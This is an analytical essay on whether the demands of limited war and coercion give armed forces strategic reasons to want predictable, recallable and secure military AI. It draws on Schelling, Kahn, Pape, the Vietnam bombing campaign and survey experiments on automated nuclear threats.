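# Does the need for calibrated force make militaries want controllable AI?

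## What would it mean for a military to demand controllable AI?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift surveillance data, propose targets and steer drones, and some weapons can already pick out a target and attack it without anyone approving the shot. The public debate about how much control people should keep over such systems has mostly concerned legal and ethical questions, such as who answers for a wrongful death and whether a machine should ever decide to attack. A strategic argument starts instead from the armed forces' own interests. Governments mostly fight to get something out of an opponent. Force that does more damage than they intended, or continues after they want it to stop, can keep them from getting it. If so, generals and ministers have selfish reasons to want AI that they can predict, limit and halt, whatever they think of the ethics.

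### Force with a political purpose

A limited war is one in which at least one side deliberately restricts its aims, means, targets or area. Korea is the standard example. American and Chinese troops fought each other there from late 1950 to 1953, but each side held back from actions that threatened to widen the war, as Osgood explains in *Limited War*, an encyclopedia entry from the 1960s. Osgood adds that limits depend partly on perspective, since the war was close to total for the two Korean governments. *Are We at War?* (2019), a book chapter on American strategy since Truman, argues instead for defining limited war by its political aim alone, so that any war for less than regime change counts as limited. That definition is simpler, but it leaves out weapons, which are what raise the question of control.

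Coercion means using threats or limited force to change what an opponent chooses to do. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) explains the idea through the economist Thomas Schelling's contrast between coercion and brute force. An army can remove a government without that government's agreement, but an air force trying to bomb the same government into signing a treaty needs it to agree.

Deterrence is coercion to prevent an action, as when NATO exercises its ground forces to persuade Russia that an attack would fail. Compellence is coercion to bring about an action or stop one, as when President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats in 1956 to make Britain, France and Israel end their operations in Egypt. A deterrent punishment is imposed only if the opponent takes the forbidden action, but a compellent one usually continues until the opponent complies, so somebody has to be able to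 turn it off. Compellence is also hard to achieve. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, whose review of five studies put its success rate at about 35 percent.

Force is calibrated when someone chooses its amount, target and timing to produce a particular political effect and no more. Limited war and coercion both seem to need calibrated force, since each depends on the opponent noticing its limits.

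The standing danger is escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. In *Understanding Escalation*, a RAND study for the US Army, Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025) add that the rise must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant, and that participants may well disagree about where the thresholds lie. Escalation is deliberate if somebody intends it, as when Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War hoping to cripple Britain's war economy. It is inadvertent if an intended act proves unexpectedly provocative, as when General Douglas MacArthur's advance towards the Yalu River in 1950 brought China into the Korean War. It is accidental if nobody intended the act itself, as when a faulty bomb hits the wrong building or two rivals' aircraft collide. Better machines can help most with accidental escalation, but they can do little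 to prevent a case like the Yalu advance, which the commander ordered.

### Weapons that select targets and software that suggests them

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action (the American military's official definition is nearly the same). A decision-support system is software that proposes assessments, targets or plans for a person to approve. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, distinguishes the two by who makes the specific decision. People using an autonomous weapon decide in advance and in general terms, such as a type of vehicle in a certain area, and the weapon determines the specifics. With decision support, people determine the specifics themselves, using information that the software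 has filtered and ranked.

Suppose that in each case the software mistakes a farmer's truck for a rocket launcher. The autonomous weapon attacks the truck unless something prevents it. With decision support, the mistake does harm only if someone accepts the identification and acts on it. How much protection this offers depends on that person. Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgment, which can lead the person to approve whatever the software recommends.

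Both categories are broad. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) divides decision support into processing intelligence and recommending targets. Among weapons, it singles out "last mile targeting", in which AI may guide a weapon that has only limited autonomy or has lost its connection to the operator. A person can closely direct such a drone at the start of its flight but no longer be directing it by the end.

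Military writers often describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, sets out the three usual positions. With a person in the loop, the weapon engages only targets the person has selected. With a person on the loop, it can engage targets by itself, but the person watches and can stop it. With the person out of the loop, it needs no human input after activation.

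These positions often describe how a crew is using a machine at a given moment, and the crew can change them. The American Patriot air-defence system, one of Blanchard and Bruun's examples, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire at a detected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites Brian Cox's similar description of a system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, as its operator prefers.

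### Five properties of a controllable system

Controllability is the degree to which those in charge can predict a system's effects, limit what it does, stop it, find out what it did and keep others from taking it over. A person's place in the loop determines only part of this. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, places systems on a spectrum from no external control to direct control.

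*Predictable effects.* A commander ordering a strike needs to know roughly what will happen. AI systems tend to fail when people use them for tasks or in settings the designers didn't have in mind, and Blanchard and Bruun note that few methods exist for predicting when and how they will fail. Good testing reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it, and sometimes nobody notices a fault until it has done serious harm.

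A military could demand that an autonomous system obey its operating limits, which are bounds on area, time, target type and number that people set before releasing it. For example, a system might be allowed to attack at most three radar vehicles, only in one valley, and only for the next forty minutes. An obedient system would stay within these limits even if it detected an ideal target just outside the valley. Such limits have the practical advantage of needing no radio link, so they still work when the enemy is jamming.

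*The ability to stop or recall* a system covers events that nobody foresaw when setting its limits, such as a ceasefire. It requires a working link and enough time for a person to see what the system is doing, understand it, decide, and get the order through before the shot. A stop button that takes ten seconds to work is useless in an engagement that lasts three seconds. ISO/IEC treats the transfer of control as a process with its own costs and with uncertainty on both the machine's side and the human's.

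A military that demands controllable AI would want a traceable account of what the system did. If a government's drone hits the wrong ship and the government wants to persuade the other side that it was an accident, it first has to confirm this for itself, and quickly. That may be difficult. Lonergan (2025) observes in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that even the engineers who develop generative AI models, which produce text and other content, struggle to reconstruct why a model gave a particular output.

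Controllable AI can mean AI that is secure against takeover. An opponent who captures a drone's command link gains full control of the drone. An opponent can also corrupt the data a system depends on (data poisoning) without touching the controls. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. For example, a defence minister can lose control of one drone and still have control of the campaign.

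These properties can conflict. The link that lets an operator recall a drone also gives the enemy a way in, and if the military removes the link, the operator can no longer recall the drone. An ordinary landmine, which some writers class as an autonomous weapon, stays where its owners put it and has no link to hijack, but it also has no off switch and keeps no record.

### Why accuracy is something else

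Accuracy is different from control, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because both sound like the opposite of indiscriminate violence. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated targeting could let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That may well be right, but accuracy measures how close a weapon lands to its aim point, not whether anyone can still change the aim.

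Calibrated force needs weapons that are accurate and can be recalled, and a military can acquire one quality without the other. For example, a government might want to destroy a coastal radar as a warning. It could send a missile that reliably lands within a metre of its aim point but can't be contacted after launch, or a drone that often misses by thirty metres but that its operator can turn round at any moment. If the opponent offers to pull back its ships while the weapon is in the air, the operator can recall the drone. The missile would destroy the radar just after the opponent had given way, and the opponent would conclude that giving way achieves nothing. If no offer comes, the missile delivers the intended warning, while the drone may hit the barracks next door and kill forty people.

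The missile is still controllable in some respects. Its effects are predictable, it goes where its crew sent it, and it has no link for an enemy to seize, but the crew can't recall it. How much that matters depends largely on the time between launch and impact. It hardly matters for a two-minute flight but matters a great deal for a weapon that circles for six hours. Terms like "human in the loop" don't capture this difference. American policy counts certain "fire and forget" missiles as human-in-the-loop weapons because a person picked the target, even if nobody can do anything about them afterwards.

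### What counts as demand

A military demands controllable AI if it is willing to give up time, money or capability to get it. Testing takes months, secure links add expense and weight, and waiting for a person's approval takes seconds that a crew under attack may not have.

Suppose a navy can buy a drone in two versions. The more expensive one has a jam-resistant link, has gone through an extra year of testing, and waits for an operator's approval before it fires. The navy shows demand for controllable AI if it chooses this version despite the higher price, the delay and the slower shot. The same choice would show very little if the two versions cost the same and fought equally well, since almost anybody would make it. If the navy buys the controllable version but switches off the approval step in the first week of a war, its demand was real but limited.

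A military's stated demand is what it says it wants in doctrine, speeches and procurement rules, while its revealed demand is what it gives up time, money or capability to get. The two can differ even when the military is sincere. For example, American policy requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review in cases of "urgent military need". The review requirement is a stated demand, and how often officials waive it, and under what pressure, would be better evidence of revealed demand. The defence act for the 2026 fiscal year now requires notice to Congress of any waiver.

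Revealed demand also needs careful interpretation. A military may cancel an erratic weapon because the weapon endangered friendly troops, broke the law or cost too much. Those reasons have little to do with calibrating force against an opponent. The strategic argument needs narrower evidence that armed forces pay for control so they can hold back, adjust or stop.

The calibrated-force argument predicts that the need for calibrated force makes armed forces willing to pay for controllable AI. Two pressures work against this. Risk can help frighten an opponent, and a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

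Risk can be useful in two ways. Brinkmanship is coercing an opponent by creating a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Tying hands is making a threat believable by removing one's own option to back down, or by making backing down more damaging to oneself. A weapon that nobody can call back might serve either purpose. Lonergan argues that autonomy and speed may make threats more credible but can also undermine reassurance, the opponent's confidence that it will escape punishment if it complies. An opponent who doubts that anyone can halt the attack has less reason to give in.

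Militaries have simpler reasons to want speed and independence. Autonomous weapons could keep working when jamming cuts the link to their operators, and senior American defence officials have said that the United States may have to develop them if its competitors do.

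## Why do limited war and coercion call for finely controlled force?

The argument starts with Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who described war as an instrument of policy in his posthumous *On War* (1832). He thought a government's aims should shape the plan of a war as well as the decision to start it, so it made no sense to ask generals for a purely military plan. Nobody can plan a war without knowing what it is for. He also recognized that a government may expect effects that military means can't produce, and he compared such a government to a person who speaks a foreign language badly and says things he doesn't intend. On his account, politicians need control over force, but that control doesn't guarantee the results they hope for.

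American writers took this up after the Korean War. Osgood's *Limited War* treats 1914 as the warning. Nobody set out to fight a world war, but governments had rigid mobilisation plans, entangled alliances and weak civilian control over their armies. To keep the war small, they would have needed to put military planning under political direction beforehand.

How much effort restraint takes is open to dispute. Echevarria (2021) observes that Osgood and Bernard Brodie, another early theorist of limited war, assumed that armed conflict escalates almost automatically to the greatest violence possible. That assumption fits poorly with Osgood's count of more than fifty limited wars in the twenty years after 1945. He explains why many of them stayed limited by ordinary conditions, such as local stakes or belligerents with limited military means. Deliberate restraint mattered most where both sides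 could have used far more force, as in Korea.

This kind of restraint cost money. Under President Eisenhower, the United States relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation against small attacks as well as large ones, partly because the administration thought it couldn't afford more wars like Korea. Critics, including Osgood, replied that few opponents would believe such a threat over a minor attack, and that carrying it out would be a catastrophe. President Kennedy's administration sided with the critics in 1961 and adopted what it called "flexible and controlled response". It created special forces for guerrilla wars, expanded the airlift that could carry troops abroad, and pressed its NATO allies to enlarge their conventional armies. This is fairly good evidence that Washington wanted choices between doing nothing and starting a nuclear war, since it paid for them. The European allies largely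 accepted the strategy for wars elsewhere but didn't want to pay for it in Europe, where they feared it would make the nuclear threat less believable.

Two other books of the period describe how a small war becomes a large one. Morton Halperin's *Limited War in the Nuclear Age* (1963) distinguishes the gradual expansion of a local war from an explosion, in which one side suddenly launches its strategic nuclear forces. Careful control of each strike helps mainly against expansion. Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) arranges conflict on a ladder of 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" up to "spasm or insensate war". The middle rungs include a declared limited conventional war and, just above it, "barely nuclear war", according to *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* on the wargamers' wiki Baloogan Campaign.

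Kahn's "barely nuclear" rung covers both a nuclear weapon that goes off by accident or without authority and one that a government uses on purpose while pretending it was an accident. The country it hits may be unable to tell which has happened. A leader who wants to stay on a low rung therefore needs to know roughly how far up the ladder a strike will go and, if it goes further than intended, needs a way to prove that this was unintended.

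### What a coercer has to be able to do

A government can limit a war on its own by holding back, but coercion is harder because it also needs the opponent's agreement. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), notes that the power to hurt succeeds best when the coercer holds it in reserve. The victim has to expect more pain if it refuses and relief if it complies. This suggests that a coercer must be able to withhold force, and to increase or stop it depending on the victim's response.

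A coercer has to inflict roughly the harm it chose and hold more in reserve. Too little harm persuades nobody, and too much can destroy what the opponent would have yielded to save. In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate puts a knife to a captive's throat to find out where the money is. The captive keeps quiet because both men know that a dead man can't tell the pirate anything. Too much force can also remove the people who could surrender. In 1847 General Winfield Scott stopped the American army outside Mexico City after others persuaded him that going in might scatter the Mexican officials and leave nobody to negotiate with. Schelling tells this story in a later chapter, quoted at length in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026).

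In limited war and coercion, the aspect of controllability that matters is predictable effects. Suppose an AI-guided strike will probably sink one patrol boat but might sink the whole flotilla. The weapon could perform very well on average and still be a poor way to send a measured warning.

The opponent also has to be able to recognise the coercer's limits. Enemies rarely negotiate these limits openly, so each side has to infer them from what the other does. In Korea, American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu River, and the other side left American ships at sea and the port area of Pusan mostly alone. Schelling argues that such limits have to be simple. "No gas" worked as a rule in the Second World War because each side could guess that the other would settle on it. A rule allowing some gas, such as only on soldiers or only in defence, would have raised questions about how much and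 where.

Finely controlled force depends on operating limits, and even rare violations can undermine them. If a fleet of drones respects a river boundary on 99 flights and crosses it on the hundredth, the opponent may well conclude that the boundary no longer holds. Some limits are also easier for machines to follow than others. A drone can check its position against a map, but a rule such as "attack only units that are themselves attacking" requires judging what those units are doing.

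The coercer then has to wait for an answer. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that a demand needs a deadline, or the opponent can put off complying forever, but the deadline has to leave enough time to comply. Threatening to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians leave by next month would be useless. Governments also answer slowly, because ministers have to consult one another, the balance of power among them may have to shift, and they may need to find a way to give in without appearing to.

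Alexander George, a political scientist who studied American coercion in Laos, Cuba and Vietnam, drew practical rules from this. He wanted top leaders to keep control of military options, build pauses into operations, coordinate military moves with diplomatic ones and leave the opponent a way out. The equivalent for an AI system is that leaders can stop it, and start it again if the opponent doesn't answer. Speed makes this difficult, and Schelling worried in 1966 about "computerized programs that threaten to take the war out of human hands". But he didn't think that time alone would solve the problem. Leaders in the First World War had plenty of time for second thoughts after the Battle of the Marne in 1914, and the war still went on for four more years.

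A pause works only if the opponent can control its forces too. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put a naval blockade around Cuba, and the Soviet government had about two days to tell its ships whether to turn back. Schelling points out that if the Soviet government had been unable to recall the ships, the blockade would inevitably have led to a clash. A military that practises coercion therefore has some reason to want its rival's weapons, as well as its own, to be controllable.

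The attack has to end if the opponent gives in. Otherwise, as Schelling notes, the opponent has no reason to comply. The stop order matters most at this point, because a few drones that fight on for an hour after a ceasefire can undo the bargain. If they did so by mistake, their government would say so, but the rival may doubt it because, as Schelling describes, states often test a rival by stopping a convoy or flying over a border and then call it an accident if they meet resistance. This makes a record of what the system did more valuable. Protecting the drones from takeover matters too, since a government can hardly promise to end an attack that somebody else might continue.

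Schelling writes, however, that the ideal way to compel someone would be an action that the coercer cannot call off but that stops automatically when the opponent complies. The opponent would then have no reason to hold out in the hope that the coercer loses its nerve. He found hardly any examples in international politics. Autonomous weapons might seem to offer one, since a government could in principle release a swarm with instructions to attack until the other side withdraws.

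But the swarm would have to recognise compliance, which often takes political judgment. In Cuba the American demand was clear and people could check whether the missiles had gone. Schelling suspected that in Vietnam the American government didn't know which kinds of help from the North mattered most to the insurgents in the South, or how much control the North had over them. A machine told to stop when the North complied would have had nothing definite to look for. In such cases people have to decide whether the opponent has done enough, and the weapons have to obey that decision. Schelling's better-known idea of a threat that leaves something to chance relaxes even this requirement.

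### How errors add up over a campaign

A made-up example shows how much precision can matter. Suppose a government aims each of its strikes at intensity 4 on some scale, and its opponent will escalate if any strike goes above 6. The actual intensities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on 4, with standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures their spread. A strike crosses the threshold if it lands more than $2/\sigma$ standard deviations above the average. If each strike has probability $p$ of doing so and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one strike in ten crosses is $1-(1-p)^{10}$.

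With a standard deviation of 1, a single strike has a 2.3 percent chance of crossing the threshold, and the chance that at least one of ten strikes crosses it is 21 percent. With a standard deviation of 2, those chances rise to 16 percent and 82 percent. A weapon that seems only somewhat less precise can therefore make a campaign likely to exceed its limits when it would otherwise probably have stayed within them.

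The government with the less precise weapon could get its ten-strike risk back down to 21 percent by aiming at intensity 2 instead of 4, but that might be too weak to persuade anybody. It should therefore be willing to pay for the more precise weapon, up to roughly the value of the extra pressure that weapon would let it safely apply.

Real systems would probably depart from this model in at least two ways. Software faults may produce rare but very large errors that would be almost impossible under a bell curve. Ten drones running the same software may also all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, where every strike in a campaign shares a single error, the chance of any crossing drops back to 2.3 percent for the more precise weapon. But when a crossing happens, all ten strikes cross together, and the opponent will find it hard to believe that it was an accident.

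### Rolling Thunder and the case against graduated pressure

The United States tried something close to this theory on North Vietnam. Operation Rolling Thunder, a bombing campaign from March 1965 to the autumn of 1968, aimed to make the North stop supporting the war in the South by raising the pressure in steps. President Johnson and his advisers chose many of the targets themselves. They kept bombers away from the Chinese border and, for long periods, from the centres of Hanoi and Haiphong. They paused the bombing several times, once for 37 days, to see how the North would respond. The North continued to support the war, and a settlement came only in 1973.

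Schelling had doubts early in the bombing campaign. He noted in *The Art of Commitment* that bombing may make a government keener to comply, but it also makes compliance more humiliating, because everyone can see that the government is giving in under attack. The other side can also misread a signal. American leaders meant a pause in the bombing as an invitation to talk, but Hanoi could just as easily take it as a sign of weakening resolve. This is the failure Clausewitz described, in which a government gets the violence it ordered but not the effect it expected.

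In *Bombing to Win* (1996), a study of air campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War, Robert Pape argues that bombing rarely coerces by hurting civilians or gradually raising the danger to them. When it does coerce, it works by convincing the opponent that its military plan will fail, which he calls denial. In his view, Rolling Thunder failed because guerrillas needed few supplies and bombing could do little to stop those supplies. American bombing was more effective in 1972, when North Vietnam had launched a conventional offensive with tanks and needed large amounts of fuel and ammunition.

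If Pape is right, a coercer should worry less about exactly how much pain it inflicts and more about destroying the right military targets quickly. Pauses may even do harm, since they give the opponent time to repair the damage. Schelling himself, in the Isegoria extracts, concedes that feeding forces slowly into a battle is usually inefficient and may be disastrous. But Pape's argument doesn't remove the need to stop when the opponent concedes. Denial is a form of coercion, and an opponent whose plan has failed gains nothing by conceding if the bombing continues.

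Even a government that has given up on using bombs to send subtle signals usually wants to avoid a bigger war, so it still needs to control the force it uses. Costlow (2023) cites the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who thought that planners of a limited war had reason to avoid unnecessary damage both to control escalation and to achieve their objectives. Controlling escalation remains a reason for restraint even if restraint doesn't help achieve those objectives.

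Rolling Thunder gives this reply some support. China sent troops to operate air defences and repair railways in North Vietnam, but it didn't enter the ground war as it had in Korea. Johnson's limits were partly meant to prevent that, and they may have helped, though China also had its own reasons to avoid a second Korea. In *Limited War Revisited*, Osgood found that the strategy of limited war still prevailed as American doctrine after the failure in Vietnam, though it was perhaps less useful than before.

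The reply supports controllable weapons more strongly when a government knows its opponent's thresholds well. In the example above, suppose that 6 is only a best guess and that the true threshold varies around it with a standard deviation of 2. Switching to the more precise weapon then cuts the risk per strike from 24 percent to 19 percent. When the government knew the threshold exactly, the same switch cut the risk from 16 percent to 2.3 percent. Precise control is therefore worth much more when both sides know the threshold, which is another reason to choose rivers and borders as limits.

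The need for control also depends on the opponent's strength. Schelling noted that North Vietnam could not respond in kind to U.S. bombing, so the main danger came from its allies. The risk of retaliation gives a government little reason to seek fine control over force against an isolated opponent that cannot escalate, but strong reason to seek it against a nuclear power.

In a passage Costlow quotes, Brodie instead calls controlling escalation "really an exercise in deterrence" and argues that even battlefield nuclear weapons seemed at least as likely to keep a war from growing as to make it grow. If he was right, a government can sometimes keep a war small by frightening its opponent, and it needs less precision than the example implies. Relying on this seems risky, particularly because such a threat works only if the opponent believes its own restraint will be rewarded. A government that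 can't hold back its weapons will struggle to offer that reward.

### Other reasons to want control

Armed forces also want control to protect their own troops and to obey the law of war, which requires them to distinguish between soldiers and civilians. Commanders want their subordinates, whether people or machines, to follow orders. Schelling recalls the sack of Jerusalem in 1099, when the Crusaders massacred the inhabitants after a hard siege, and quotes a historian's judgment that discipline was powerless to prevent such things.

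These motives apply in every war. An army fighting for its country's survival has as much reason as any other to avoid shelling its own battalions, and perhaps more, since it may be short of men. But if the coercion argument is right, the demand for control should fall as a war becomes less limited, because a government that hopes to get less from its opponent by agreement has less need to limit its violence. Similarly, Clausewitz thought political considerations could disappear altogether only in a war of life and death fought from pure hatred.

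Militaries' demand for finely controlled force probably varies with the scale of the war. Schelling describes the Second World War as restrained mainly in that the fighting stopped on the day of surrender. Even so, the United States wanted to leave in place a Japanese government that could order its soldiers on the Pacific islands to lay down their arms. This suggests that as a war grows, militaries would give up fine limits on targets and intensity fairly early and keep the ability to end the fighting longest. Demand may also differ between sides in the same war. In Korea, the Americans had much more reason to want careful limits than either Korean government did.

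The best way to tell these motives apart is to look for features that only a coercer needs. Suppose a drone is heading for a legitimate target, will probably hit it and poses no danger to friendly troops. Its owners have no general legal duty to recall it, and no reason to do so for fear of friendly fire. A military that pays a lot for the ability to recall such a drone probably expects to bargain.

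The motives overlap in practice. Schelling thought that governments in the Second World War followed the Geneva conventions mostly because they wanted the enemy to treat their own prisoners well, so some obedience to the law is a kind of bargain. It is also hard to measure how limited a war is. Osgood's 1957 definition of limited war depends partly on whether the combatants make their utmost military effort, but War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that it gives no usable account of what counts as effort. Anyone testing the prediction has to judge how limited a war is from its aims and stakes, because judging it from how tightly the armies controlled their weapons would be circular.

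Soldiers and politicians may also want control for different reasons. Biddle reports that military professionals, particularly American ones, are uncomfortable with treating force as bargaining. They believe in fighting an enemy rather than negotiating with him, and they dislike being told that success depends on his cooperation. A general who asks for a reliable stop order may simply want weapons that obey. Presidents and ministers are more likely to want force calibrated for political effect, as Johnson did when he went through the target lists himself.

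## When does a state gain by giving up control?

Schelling's work supplies much of the case for finely controlled force and the best-known argument for giving up some of that control. Coercion fails if the opponent doesn't believe the threat, and some threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would badly hurt the side that made them. Schelling notes that nobody thought Winston Churchill had checked his calculations before promising that the British would fight on the beaches, since people expect nations to defend their own soil. Britain's declaration of war over Poland was different, according to *Arms and Influence*, because it was a matter of policy, and governments can reconsider policies. A threat to start a nuclear war over someone else's territory is even harder to believe if the rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

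Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his example of two mountaineers roped together at the edge of a drop. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one can step closer to the edge or stand on one foot on loose gravel. The other may then give in before somebody slips. This is brinkmanship. Governments practised it before anyone had a theory of it, and Arms Control Wonk (2017) points out that Schelling neither coined the word nor inspired the practice.

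### Why a one percent risk can be enough

Suppose a government is defending a stake it values at 10, its rival values the same stake at 20, and each side would lose 1,000 in a war. The defender has good reason to doubt a threat of certain war, because the rival would lose 1,000 over something worth 20. But the rival can take steps that create only a small chance of war, $p$. The defender then loses $1000p$ on average by holding out and 10 by giving in, so it should give in once the risk passes 1 percent. The rival can accept a risk of up to 2 percent because it values the stake at 20. The defender should therefore yield first, although in practice neither side knows the other's limit and both may raise the risk in steps to find out.

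This assumes that the danger disappears when the defender gives in. If a chance $q$ of war remains even then, the defender should yield only if

$$1000p > 10 + 1000q, \quad \text{or} \quad p - q > 0.01.$$

A 5 percent risk easily passes this test if compliance reduces it to zero, but does not pass if compliance reduces it only to 4.5 percent, even though it is just as frightening. This matters for automated weapons because some of their dangers, such as software faults and false alarms, may depend little on whether the opponent complies.

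### Throwing away the steering wheel

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a driver who swerves alone loses 10 points, the one who goes straight gains 10, and each loses 1,000 in a crash. A driver should then swerve if she thinks there is more than a 1 percent chance that the other won't. The other driver can convince her he won't by throwing his steering wheel out of the window where she can see it.

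Throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken is the purest form of tying hands. It fails if the other driver doesn't notice in time, and it kills both drivers if she has just thrown out her own wheel, so it depends on her keeping control of her car.

Governments usually do something milder. *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) distinguishes signals that tie hands from signals that sink costs. A leader ties his hands by making a public threat, which costs nothing at first but embarrasses him if he backs down. He sinks costs by mobilising an army, which he pays for whatever happens. A tripwire force, which does both, is a small body of troops near the border that is too weak to win but whose deaths would probably drag their country into the war.

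After any of these signals, a person still has to decide to fight, and a doomsday machine would remove that decision. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a device that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks with nuclear weapons, but it hasn't yet told the Americans, so the device deters nobody. The real Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system, Perimeter, which left the last step to an officer in a bunker. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter's explanation of the appeal: "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". The paper adds that people would still have to design such a system, switch it on and decide not to use the override, if there was one.

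### How people respond to an automated nuclear threat

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. Participants read a scenario set in 2030, after the war in Ukraine had ended. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there.

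In one version Putin kept the decision to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order. Participants then estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat, and said how strongly they supported Britain joining in.

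The first study included a sentence stating that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz cut that sentence from the later studies, along with the matching sentence about Putin, because a real system might well include an override. They expected the change to make any effect harder to detect.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
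| Versions each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant difference (about 39 percent in both versions) |
| Effect on support for defying the threat | Down | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |
| Effect on the perceived chance of a mistaken launch | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant difference |

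In Study 1, 20 percent of people who read the automated version strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the other version. Support for defying it was still between 42 and 47 percent. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute that support to Britain's treaty commitment to Estonia and to some participants suspecting that Russia was bluffing.

The effect on credibility among the public looks solid, since it persisted with the softer wording. Schwartz and Horowitz later put the rise at over 13 points for a public sample of more than 1,000, in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). That figure seems to come from Study 2, in which case the softer wording didn't shrink the effect.

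The evidence that automation makes people back down is weaker. It comes from Study 1 and from the MPs, who became less willing to defy Russia but didn't think a nuclear attack was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when nobody could reason with the computer, and so preferred the safer course. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters, in which case it helped mainly by making it less embarrassing to give in. The sample was small, and each MP read both versions and could probably guess what the researchers were comparing, so the result is only tentative.

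In Study 1, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO defied Russia, and the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by over 13 points even if NATO stayed within Putin's limits. In the earlier example's terms, $p$ and $q$ rose by about the same amount, so participants had hardly any more reason to comply than before. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might itself push a target to back down. That would make sense if participants expected Russia to switch the system off once it had Estonia, but the threat they read included no such promise.

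An earlier version of the paper also describes a group that read a vaguer threat that didn't explicitly mention nuclear use. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found that both explicit threats, the automated one and the one Putin controlled himself, were more credible and more effective than the vague one. A leader can therefore gain something by making an explicit threat, without giving up any control. The automated threat also had a drawback for Russia, since it made the British public more supportive of military spending than the vague threat did, though not more than the explicit threat Putin controlled.

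Real targets wouldn't have the certainty that the survey gave its participants. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* acknowledges that a government would be unlikely to show a rival the source code of its launch system, because the rival might find a weakness in it. If automation gave an advantage, governments would also have a reason to claim falsely that they had automated. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be easier to believe from a country that was losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust his officers. They call the effects they found "meaningful but modest".

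Russia suited the scenario partly because, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, it has made no public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the results carry over to conventional weapons. An autonomous drone that can sink one ship creates far less fear than a nuclear missile, and a threat to use it is easier to believe to begin with.

### Cheap weapons and believable threats

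Autonomous weapons could make conventional threats more credible in a simpler way, by making them cheap to carry out. Sterbenz and Trager start from a standard condition for when a state making a threat, which they call the challenger, is willing to fight:

$$p v_c - c_c > 0.$$

Here $p$ is the challenger's chance of winning, $v_c$ is the prize's value to it, and $c_c$ is its cost of fighting. Suppose a powerful state has a 90 percent chance of winning a prize worth 10. If sending soldiers would cost it 12, the expression equals −3 and its threat is a bluff. If autonomous weapons cut the cost to 4, the expression equals +5 and the threat is genuine. A weak opponent that can see the lower cost has good reason to believe the threat.

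A strong opponent can hit back at the challenger's cities, and cheaper weapons do little to prevent that. If the expected damage at home is 200, cutting the cost of sending forces from 12 to 4 reduces the total only from 212 to 204. Massing inexpensive drones on the border of a nuclear power therefore does little to show that a state is willing to fight. Sterbenz and Trager expect states in that position to keep using tripwire forces and other signals that put lives at risk, and they think such signals will matter more as machines take over other military jobs.

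This argument is about cost, and it gives a state no reason to want weapons it can't recall. In one of Sterbenz and Trager's examples, the United States carried out 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 without a pilot dying, and people flew those drones by remote control. A state could have weapons that are both cheap and controllable, as long as the communication links and testing don't cost too much.

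Cheap force may also bring more conflict. Sterbenz and Trager expect powerful states to start disputes over issues they would previously have let go. They also argue that once mobilising costs little, it is weaker evidence of a state's determination in a particular crisis, so strong states will rely more on their reputation for following through. That can lead them into wars they would rather avoid, because backing down would damage that reputation.

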